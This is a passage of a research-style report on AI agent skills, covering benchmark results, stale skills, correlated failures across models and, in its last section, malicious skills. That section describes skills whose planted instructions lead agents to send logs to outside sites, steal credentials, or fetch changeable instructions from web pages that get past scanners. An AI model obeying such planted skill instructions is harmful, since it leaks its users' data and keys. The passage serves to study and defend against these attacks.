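Bad instructions only partly explain the lower scores. In ten of twelve audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never looked at the skill, so the instructions can't have misled it. The team picked runs with extreme results to audit, so they may not be typical, but something else about the set-up probably lowered the scores. In Claude Code, for example, writing the skill sometimes used up the whole attempt. One self-written skill required a unit for a 3D scan that was wrong under the original test, which put the answer out by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the skill's interpretation, so the instruction may not have been a mistake.

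The agents in these results wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the results don't rule out that models can write useful skills. Skills did much better when Zhang and colleagues' system revised them using test results. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote skills from records of earlier runs. Those skills raised scores on new tasks in 75% of 150 combinations of task type, skill writer and skill user.

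### Quality scores for public skills

Separately from its benchmark, the February version of *SkillsBench* reports quality scores for 47,150 public skills. Each skill could get up to three points each for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. The average was 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for the skills in the benchmark. The appendix that presents the scores doesn't explain who or what assigned them.

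The GW OSPO essay combines the two results and concludes that skills work but most public ones are badly built. The scores are weak evidence for the second claim because they rate a skill's text, not what happens when an agent uses it. The benchmark also can't show whether a skill that scores 6 helps less than one that scores 10, because it included only skills that scored at least 9.

Marketplaces give skills much higher ratings, and they also don't test whether a skill works in new settings. Cao and colleagues found that SkillNet rated only 0.5% of its software-engineering skills "Poor" for whether an agent could carry them out, and none "Poor" for safety. SkillHub's scores also cluster near the top, so they hardly help users choose. SkillsMP publishes no ratings.

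Huang and colleagues tested whether a skill's text predicts its usefulness. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills for the same model and type of task and asked which would work better. On 151 pairs with a measurable difference, it chose correctly 46.4% of the time, which is close to chance. When the skills differed by five points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time. The 15.8% figure must come from fewer pairs, so it is less certain, but GPT-5.4 seems to have favored fluent general advice over specific instructions. In one pair, the better spreadsheet skill included a warning that some programs don't calculate formulas and an instruction to enter the computed values. The worse one contained general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding".

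Layout also had no significant effect on any of the six models when Huang and colleagues rewrote the same skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose.

Better criteria may help. Huang and colleagues found that the more useful skills shared three features. They explain how failures happen, give specific actions, and list risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, the judge chose correctly 73.8% of the time, though that figure is probably too high because the criteria came from pairs in the same collection. In a stronger test, new skills were written using the criteria, and scores rose in all nine combinations tested, but only by 1.55 points on average. A generic list that included clarity, completeness and formatting lowered scores by 0.59 points.

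Other ways of scoring text have similar limits. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) uses a model to judge what fixed rules can't check, such as whether a realistic request would trigger the skill, but the scores depend on which model it uses. *SkillEval* (2026) cites evidence that a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two candidates.

Cheng and colleagues chose skills by comparing the operations a task requires with those each skill supports. On 23 tasks, this raised pass rates by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points over choosing by relevance, or little more than one task. A structural check is still worth running because it can find a missing file or an empty description, but among skills that pass it, a higher score is poor evidence of usefulness.

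### What authors change

*How Agent Skills Evolve*, the study of GitHub histories introduced earlier, shows where skill authors put their effort. Its most detailed analysis covers 5,628 frequently edited skills. Models labelled most of the changes, and their labels matched human labels 82–91% of the time.

Instructions for carrying out the task accounted for 18.6% of changes, background knowledge for 14.7%, steps for recovering from failure for 7.1%, and steps for checking results for 4.7%. The last two shares are low partly because many skills have no such steps to edit. In the wider sample, only 35.2% of skills had steps for checking results, and 49.6% had steps for recovering from failure. Overall, authors edited instructions for carrying out the task about four times as often as checking steps. If nearly all skills contain those instructions, the ratio falls to about 1.4 when checking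 steps are counted only in skills that have them. So most of the neglect happens when authors first write the skill.

Cao and colleagues found verification instructions in 73.7% of software-engineering skills, about twice the share in the GitHub study. The two studies used different samples and probably different definitions. Software is also easier to check than most work, because an agent can run the program it has just written.

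About half of the changes (50.4%) improved skills that already worked, for example by filling in missing detail or making the skill easier for an agent to find. When the study classified the same changes by kind of edit, 13.1% made skills simpler. Most consecutive edits (83.1%) came within a week of each other, and only 6.0% came more than a month apart. This suggests authors were adjusting new skills more than maintaining old ones. However, few skills were more than six months old when the study's records ended in April 2026.

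Authors seldom edited skills to improve security, and the edits they did make for that purpose rarely changed what security scanners reported. The researchers ran two scanners before and after 876 such edits. The number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the edits according to one scanner and 10.8% according to the other. It rose after 12.5% and 7.3%. An unchanged count doesn't prove that an edit failed, because the author may have fixed a problem that the scanner never detected. (Skills that are harmful on purpose are a separate matter.)

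### Silent staleness

The research-budget skill in the GW OSPO essay, which Duncan Brown wrote for Syracuse University, contains the university's staff benefit rates, its federal overhead agreement, and sponsors' limits on salaries. A researcher describes a project in plain English and gets back a complete spreadsheet.

Suppose, using invented rates, that overhead rises from 50% to 52% in July and nobody updates the skill. For a project with $200,000 in direct costs, the skill will enter $100,000 for overhead instead of $104,000. The formulas work, the total adds up, and running the skill again gives the same answer. The skill still has the first three properties of a reliable skill, but it applies last year's rate, and nothing in the spreadsheet shows the researcher that the rate is out of date.

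*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) calls this *silent staleness* and measures it in skills for using particular software. The researchers selected 105 new releases of 57 software projects, and every release made part of the existing skills obsolete, with a median of 92 lines. Because they chose the releases, the result doesn't show that every software update has this effect.

They then gave six leading agents the old skills and the official record of what had changed in the software, and asked them to update the skills. The main score rewards an agent for changing stale lines and penalises it for changing others:

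```
F1 = 2 × stale lines changed / (all stale lines + all old lines changed)
```

An agent that changed 100 lines, including 60 of 92 stale ones, would score 120/192, or 62.5%. The six agents averaged between 29.9% and 69.7%. Some missed whole files that needed changes, while others edited too broadly and changed lines that were still right. The score is strict because even a harmless improvement to a valid line counts against the agent. But the agents had a complete list of what had changed, which the maintainer of a budget skill lacks.

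Software can watch for some changes automatically, but a skill may mention a version number or web address without depending on it. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a program that first identifies which details a skill relies on, then checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed, whereas checking every detail gave false alarms 40% of the time. More than half of the 599 cases were easy because the text was identical or only its formatting had changed. The best version of SkillGuard missed about a quarter of the real changes.

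A model fixed a skill at the first attempt 78% of the time when told which detail was outdated, but 10% of the time when told only that the skill was outdated. SkillGuard needs a reliable source to check against, such as a public list of software versions, so it could miss a new overhead rate in a university's internal document.

### When users cannot judge a skill

The researcher uses the budget skill because they don't know the rules for benefits and overhead, so they are a poor judge of whether it applies those rules correctly. A grants officer could spot the old rate at once but has much less need of the skill. The GW OSPO essay warned about this gap in expertise between authors and users.

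Users without that expertise can still check the log to see whether the agent loaded the skill, and run the same request several times to see whether the results are consistent. Judging whether the procedure is right, or still right, requires an expert or a trustworthy answer to compare with. Consistent results can be misleading, as with the budget skill, because a stale skill may give the same wrong answer every time.

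Reading a skill isn't a reliable way to judge its quality. The essay's author and students found public engineering skills with neat headings and confidently worded instructions that a practitioner would question. Asking a model to judge may not help much either, because GPT-5.4 did badly at choosing the more useful of the skills by reading their text.

### What testing and maintenance can catch

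A skill's author can also share their expertise by including tests with the skill. For the budget skill, these could be several project descriptions with budgets that the grants office has approved. Each test should run with and without the skill. *SkillTester* (2026) gives a skill no credit for a success if the agent never used the skill. *How Agent Skills Evolve* recommends repeating such tests after every edit to check whether success, safety or cost has got worse.

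A few test runs are not enough to catch an occasional fault. If an edit lowers a skill's success rate from 90% to 70%, three runs will still all succeed about a third of the time. Tests also miss any mistake that the author made in both the skill and the expected answers. They can also be misleading about whether a skill is current. Tests based on last year's approved budgets would pass a skill that uses the old overhead rate and fail one that uses the new rate, so someone has to update the tests when the rules change.

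Naming a maintainer gives users someone to report faults to and makes one person responsible for fixing them. But the maintainer may never hear about errors that users can't recognise, and may leave without finding a successor. A long version history doesn't prove that anyone is maintaining a skill. Cao and colleagues found that most software-engineering skills on ClawHub hadn't changed since their first release, and that some with many versions had the same content published repeatedly.

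Review dates suit rules that change on a schedule. The budget skill could be due for review before each new financial year, by someone in the grants office. It would be safer still for its script to refuse to run once the rates expire:

```
if date.today() > date(2027, 6, 30):
    sys.exit("These rates have expired. Stop and tell the user.")
```

This exposes a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. It would not detect that a sponsor had changed its salary limit in March, or that a reviewer had moved the date forward without checking the rates. The agent could also ignore the message and use the old rates in the skill's files.

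Retirement means withdrawing a skill that no longer works. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace of skills that fetch data from websites. Every six hours, software on each agent's machine sends harmless requests to check that the sites still respond and that their data has the same structure. Unreliable skills rank lower in search results, and broken ones disappear until they pass again. The rule for demoting a skill automatically after repeated failures is still unfinished. These checks would miss the budget skill's error, because an outdated percentage has the same structure as a current one. Even if the grants office withdrew the skill by hand, a researcher who installed it last year would still have the old copy.

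## Failures that agents share

Suppose a researcher who can't judge a grant budget asks agents running Claude, GPT and Gemini to each prepare it, and the university accepts any total that at least two of them reach. If all three use a skill that still contains last year's overhead rate, they will agree on the wrong total. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several agents fail together because they depend on the same faulty thing. The check may even do harm, because three matching budgets look more trustworthy than one.

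People often assume that using different models protects a group from failing together. It helps with some shared errors and does little about others.

### Where shared errors come from

| What the agents share | Example with `incident-report` | Do different models help? |
| - | - | - |
| The same model | Three copies of Claude all call a weak suspicion "confirmed" | Often |
| Similar training | Claude and GPT both assume that a log without a time zone uses UTC, a common convention | Only partly |
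| The same skill | `timeline.py` puts events in the wrong order when a log mixes time zones | Not if every agent trusts the script |

Faults in skills are rarely obvious enough for an agent to avoid. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 125 failed runs to a skill by showing that the same agent could do the task with no skill or a different one. In 86 of these runs, a skill that seemed relevant led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. The study tested only Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show whether other models would make the same mistakes.

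*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures a group's protection by the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough agents to carry a vote. If three of five reviewers must approve an action, and three of them read the same outdated data, that number is one. It is also one if those three run different models but share a skill. Adding reviewers doesn't raise the number unless the number of required votes also rises. This is a worst-case count, so it doesn't measure how likely a fault is to mislead the group.

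### A simple case

Suppose `n` agents attempt the same task with one shared skill. The skill is defective for that task with probability `q`, in which case every agent fails. Otherwise, each agent errs independently with probability `p`. If each agent had its own skill, with its own independent chance of a defect, the formula would be different:

```
all fail, one shared skill:   q + (1 − q)pⁿ
all fail, separate skills:    (q + (1 − q)p)ⁿ
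```

With `q` = 0.02, `p` = 0.1 and three agents:

| Outcome | One shared skill | Separate skills |
| - | - | - |
| A particular agent fails | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| At least two fail, so a majority vote fails | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| All three fail | 2.1% | 0.16% |

Sharing skills doesn't change how often each agent fails, but it makes all of them about 13 times as likely to fail together. The effect on a majority vote is much smaller because two agents can easily fail by chance, whichever skills they have. Sharing therefore matters most where one dissenting agent can stop a mistake, for example when any reviewer can block a payment.

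The calculation assumes that a vote fails whenever two agents are wrong, even if their answers differ. It also assumes that separately written skills have unrelated faults, which is doubtful when so many public skills are copies of others. Finally, it assumes that the agents' other errors are independent, but the next part of this section shows that they aren't.

The least realistic assumption may be that a defect makes every agent fail. If each agent had an even chance of noticing the defect and working around it, all three would fail 0.43% of the time with a shared skill and 0.13% with separate ones, still about a threefold gap. Most skills also aren't simply sound or defective. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) estimated the effects of 103 skills on 15 tasks and found that over 90% helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The individual estimates were noisy, but they suggest treating `q` as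 the share of tasks on which a skill misleads agents rather than the share of skills that are bad.

### How alike different models' errors are

The largest early study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

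Models from different companies can make very similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option may be more tempting than the others.

Newer studies also find strong correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and converted the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

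```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)
```

Here `k` is the number of judges and `φ` is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from some tasks being hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human judges disagreed, and could attribute only 7% of the panel's shortfall to it. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), by contrast, attributes most of the association between models' errors to shared difficulty. The two papers used different tasks and measures. If difficulty is inferred from the models' own mistakes, it also includes anything that their similar training makes hard for all of them, which may explain part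 of the disagreement.

Another paper shows why choosing a model from a different family may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

```
both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

`p₁` and `p₂` are the models' error rates, and `ρ` is the correlation between their errors. In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models err 10% of the time, that reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce joint errors to 2.0%. Measured joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal states, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An accurate checker is usually a better choice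 than one picked only because another company made it.

Average correlations can also hide a common cause. In the simple case above, the correlation between two agents' errors is only 0.15 with a shared skill, yet all three agents fail together 13 times as often as with separate skills. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar gap among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is just 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key could account for part of it.

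### What mixing models achieves

Mixing different models still works better than using copies of one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs by majority vote on 224 coding problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

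The closest parallel to a shared skill is a shared specification. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a missile-launch program from the same specification, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five harnesses. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test and then ran on a million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

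Majority votes among three programs nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a few poor programs, one of which failed 10,469 times. The trios that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because of the same mistake. Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the authors make. The most common mistake was drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

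Voting can also be worse than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

Choosing models that behave differently may reduce shared failures more than choosing models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the structure of 38 models' answers to unrelated questions by testing how well the answers compressed together. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is worthwhile, but the models'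 errors were still far from independent.

### Algorithmic monoculture

The broader worry is *algorithmic monoculture*, in which everyone relies on the same system. The term comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. A defective shared skill fits the comparison well. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when the shared system works as intended.

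In one model of hiring, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranked the remaining candidates itself, its independent judgment might correct a mistake in the algorithm's ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

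This applies to agents that compete for the same limited things, such as job candidates. It doesn't apply directly to agents writing outage reports, since one good report doesn't prevent another. Even in hiring, the harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

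Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs to measure the effect on individual applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the model's top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Much of that difference is expected, because accurate firms would also reject the same unsuitable people.

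### When sharing is worth it

Sharing also has benefits, because a good skill can lower `p` for every agent at once. Huang and colleagues gave six models the same spreadsheet skill, and all of them improved, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. Sharing can also lower `q`, because the effort that would go into checking three skills can go into checking one. A single repair can then help every user if it reaches their installed copies.

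How large these gains have to be depends on which failure matters. Starting again from `p` = 10% and `q` = 2%, one shared skill beats three separate ones under these conditions:

| What matters | Improvement that sharing has to bring |
| - | - |
| The average quality of each agent's work | Any reduction in `p` or `q` |
| A majority of three being right | `p` below 8.2%, or `q` below 1.1% |
| At least one of three being right | `q` below 0.06%; lowering `p` alone is never enough |

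The first row covers most everyday use, in which agents do separate jobs and nobody compares their answers. Correlation then doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes them come in batches. One faulty report a week may be easier to handle than 50 on the same day. The most popular public skills have hundreds of thousands of installs each, so they could produce very large batches.

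The improvements required in the second row are plausible. Three agents sharing a skill use it three times as often as one agent would, so its faults might show up in a third of the time. If that cut `q` to 0.67%, a majority vote would fail 3.4% of the time, less than with separate skills, but all three agents would still fail together nearly five times as often. Faults could instead take longer to find, because agents with the same faulty skill may all give the same answer, while agents with separate skills would disagree when one skill was wrong.

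Without a shared skill, many users would have no skill at all rather than three good, separately written ones. In the SkillsBench runs by Li and colleagues, skills cut the average failure rate from 66.1% to 49.5%. If errors were otherwise independent, three agents with no skill would all fail 29% of the time. With a shared skill that misled all three on 2% of tasks but still gave the 49.5% average, they would all fail 13% of the time. But on work that agents already do well, where each fails less than about 27% of the time without help, a shared skill that misleads all three on 2% of tasks makes it more likely that they all fail, however good the skill is otherwise.

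A group can also have one agent work without a shared skill. Suppose two agents use the skill and a third, without it, fails 20% of the time. All three then fail together 0.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% when all three use the skill. But a majority vote fails 6.5% of the time instead of 4.7%, because the third agent is a weaker voter. That agent is therefore more useful for raising objections that somebody investigates than for casting an equal vote.

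### The missing measurement

Researchers have not measured whether sharing a skill makes different models' errors more alike. The studies of correlated errors gave models the same questions but no skills. Studies of skills mostly report average scores, which don't show whether two models failed on the same tasks.

Some related results suggest that sharing a skill may only slightly increase the chance that different models fail together. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 web-development skills on four models, in 117 combinations of skill and project. A skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.12. All four models did worse in only 4% of the combinations, compared with the roughly 6% that their individual rates would imply if the losses were unrelated. However, the skills' effects were small and each test ran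 only three times, so random variation may have hidden some agreement between models.

*SkillEval*, by contrast, found that different agents tend to gain more from skills on the same tasks. It used SkillsBench results from 18 combinations of model and harness. When two combinations were compared on a pair of tasks, the same task gained more from its skills under both 72% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. The comparison left out pairs of tasks with similar gains, which makes agreement more likely. It also measures where skills help rather than where agents fail, and two models can gain equally from a skill while failing on different attempts.

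Shared text can make copies of one model behave alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four copies to decide separately whether to participate, with a target participation rate of one in three. When all four saw the same random identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Giving each copy a private identifier largely removed the problem. The result held for both GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the researchers didn't test groups that mixed the two.

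The same comparison of shared and private inputs would work for skills:

1. Choose several hundred tasks with answers that a program can check. For each kind of task, have three experts write a skill without seeing one another's work.
2. Run three models from different companies on every task with each of the three skills, and also with none. Use one harness, put the skill in the prompt so that every model reads it, and repeat each run several times.
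3. Combine the finished runs into groups of three, some in which all the agents had the same skill and some in which each had a different one.
4. Compare how often all three fail, how often a majority fails, and how often the wrong answers match.

Each pairing of model and skill would appear in the same proportion in both kinds of group. The groups would therefore have the same tasks and the same average error rates, and any difference in joint failures beyond chance would come from sharing. If the figures in the simple case were right, 500 tasks would produce about ten complete failures with a shared skill and one with separate skills. With fewer tasks, the experiment could easily miss the difference.

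The repeated runs would also supply groups made up of copies of one model, which gives four kinds of group to compare:

| | Same skill | Different skills |
| - | - | - |
| Copies of one model | Share model and skill | Share only the model |
| Different models | Share only the skill | Share neither, apart from similar training |

If giving agents the same skill instead of different ones adds as many joint failures in the bottom row as in the top, using different models doesn't protect against faulty skills. If it adds far fewer in the bottom row, models from different companies are catching some of the faults.

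A further set of runs could use skills with a planted error, such as an expired overhead rate, to measure how often each model follows the error and how often it detects it. In the simple case, every agent is assumed to follow it every time. Reanalysing old results would be an easier first step. For example, the task-by-task records from the SKILLGEN study could show whether models that shared a skill also failed on the same tasks. But one model wrote all of those skills, so even different skills may have had some of the same faults.

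## Malicious skills and trust

Some people publish skills that are meant to do harm. A malicious skill can reach as many agents as one with an accidental error, such as an outdated rate, whatever models those agents run. The author of a malicious skill also has a reason to hide the problem.

### Why skills differ from ordinary packages

Attackers have long hidden malicious programs in software packages. These programs usually run when someone installs or loads the package. A skill can also contain such a program, but its instructions alone can do harm. Suppose a stranger publishes a copy of `incident-report` with a fifth step that tells the agent to send the log to an outside website for "validation". The folder contains no malicious program, but the agent sends the log using access its user has already given it, and the step looks like part of the job.

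*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) traces the problem to the format's design. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. A user approves a skill once, and the approval lasts. A skill can list the tools it needs, but the standard doesn't require harnesses to restrict it to those tools. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, had tighter limits. They ran on their makers' servers, could make only the kinds of request they had declared, and had to pass a review. But making a plugin took programming knowledge, whereas anyone can write a skill.

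The harness determines how much a malicious skill can access. Li and colleagues point out that the same `SKILL.md` runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but can have the user's full access to the machine in Claude Code. Claude Code now offers isolation modes that it lacked when skills first appeared.

The model matters too, because a harmful instruction works only if the model follows it. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills for a benchmark and ran each one with a real agent. The attack worked in 94.5% of the skills that relied on code and 75.8% of those that relied on instructions alone. A group of agents running different models might therefore have some protection against harmful instructions, if the models refuse different ones, but little against a harmful script that every agent runs.

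### Confirmed malicious skills

The most careful measurement comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 entries from the registries skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026 and narrowed them down in stages:

1. Pattern matching, with GPT-5.2 to help read the written instructions, picked out 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, with a limit of 60 seconds, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign.
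3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 malicious skills made up 0.16% of the entries, or about one in 630. They contained 632 instances of harmful techniques, about four per skill, and the researchers rated 72% of these critical or high in severity. Most instances (84%) were in `SKILL.md`, while 8.5% were in scripts. A harmless name did not mean a skill was safe, since one of the worst presented itself as a calculator. A single actor who imitated well-known brands published 54% of the malicious skills, so the number of attackers can't be inferred from the number of skills.

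The true number of malicious skills is probably higher. Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the candidates that the test runs had not confirmed and judged 1.9% to be real attacks that needed several sessions to act. If that sample is typical, there were about 80 more. Another 93% contained code that did not run within the 60 seconds, and the paper doesn't establish how much of it was harmful. The registries removed all 157 reported skills. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malicious.

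### Careless leaks

Many skills expose passwords and keys by accident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, analysed 17,022 skills, a random 10% of those on SkillsMP, and found leaks in 520. They attributed 437 to carelessness and 83 to malice. Several of the researchers also worked on the study by Liu and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

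The most common mistake was logging keys, which accounted for 73.5% of the careless issues. For example, a programmer has a script print a key to check that the key has loaded correctly. This does less damage in ordinary software, but an agent's harness passes the script's output to the model, so the key enters the context window and can appear in a later answer.

A smaller group of 107 skills had keys written into their own files, which exposes the author's account instead of the user's. Few such keys may still work. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) found 12 working credentials in a search of 238,180 skills.

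Authors who had carelessly left keys in their skills' files fixed 91.6% of these cases once they knew about them. SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills.

### ClawHavoc

The best-known campaign targeted ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. In late January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Attackers uploaded hundreds of skills disguised as popular tools, such as cryptocurrency tools and video summarisers. Most included instructions for the user or agent to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data.

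The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. News reports such as *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) spread the figure of 341, but larger counts soon followed.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it covers |
| - | - | - | - |
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | Malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub |
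| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | Malicious packages from 12 accounts |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Malicious skills among more than 10,700 on ClawHub |

Koi's two counts are consistent, because ClawHub almost quadrupled in size between them and attackers kept uploading malicious skills. The share of malicious skills fell from 12% to about 8%. The figure of 1,184 comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. It is higher than Koi's later count, probably because Antiy counted uploaded packages, including some that ClawHub had already removed. Counts also depend on how researchers treat copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or author.

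The widely repeated claim that malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry looks wrong. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Cisco that more than 800 malicious skills made up that share, but by Koi's totals, 20% would be over 2,000 skills.

ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus programs, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills there between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, followed the ClawHavoc template but used a new server and different malware, so they could have come from the same group or from imitators. One of the original campaign's servers was also still active more than three months after Koi exposed it. ClawHub deleted the five skills, banned the accounts, and announced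 on 1 June that NVIDIA would help with screening. Koi and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such skills, so they have an interest in stressing the danger, but ClawHub's response suggests that it accepted the findings.

### Why popularity is weak evidence

A download counter records requests, which a program can make as easily as a person. Reviews and stars need accounts, which are easy to create. An attacker can therefore make a new skill look established before anyone has used it.

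Real popularity doesn't prove that a skill is safe either. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and only later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Li and colleagues, who seem to be describing the same campaign, report that it ran throughout July and also reached automated build machines, which can install the same skill many times. The 1.7 million downloads could therefore mean far fewer victims. Still, the download count gave people who relied on it to choose a skill no information about the code added later.

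A skill's reputation can also pass to someone who did nothing to earn it. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that outsiders could have taken over. Registries still listed 121 skills that pointed to these repositories, including one with more than 1,000 installs.

Popular skills on ClawHub have had problems too. Rotifer, a small site, scanned the 50 most-downloaded skills twice and found the second time that ClawHub had delisted two of the top ten. A third of the 50 had a "suspicious" label, though such labels are often false alarms.

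### What remains after delisting

When a registry delists a skill, new users can no longer find it there, but installed copies keep working.

Chen and colleagues found that keys deleted from 107 repositories were still present in more than 50 independent forks, so an author who leaks a key has to revoke it as well as delete it. They also traced one malicious component to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

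Malicious skills can remain available after the attacker's original account is gone. In a campaign that began in July 2026, that account had gone by 26 November, but the company AIR Security still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Most were forks, and 20 belonged to real developers whose projects the attacker had altered with a stolen access token. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the skills was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

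Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not stop it, because some malicious skills change the settings of the machine or harness so that their code keeps running. The user also has to replace any passwords the skill could have read. Koi's Clawdex tool checks installed skills against a list of known malicious ones. Clawdex is itself a skill, and Koi later found fake security-scanning skills among the malicious ones, so users need to be sure they have the real Clawdex.

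### What each defence can establish

| Defence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| - | - | - |
| Scanning | Whether the files contain anything the scanner recognises as suspicious | Whether a suspicious action suits the skill's purpose |
| Test run | What the skill did on those tasks | What it does later or in other conditions |
| Signature | Who signed the files, and that nobody has changed them since | Whether the signer is honest |
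| Provenance | Where the skill came from and what has changed | Whether the original was safe |
| Restricted permissions | A limit on what the skill can reach | Misuse of access that the task needs |
| Explicit approval | That someone agreed to use the skill | Whether that person understood it |

Scanning and test runs can miss later changes because they examine a skill before people use it. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) describes a demonstration from June in which a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to read further instructions from a web page. The skill passed every check, and the firm then changed the page. A signature would not have helped, since it covers the link but not the linked page. A skill is easier to check if all its instructions are in its own folder.

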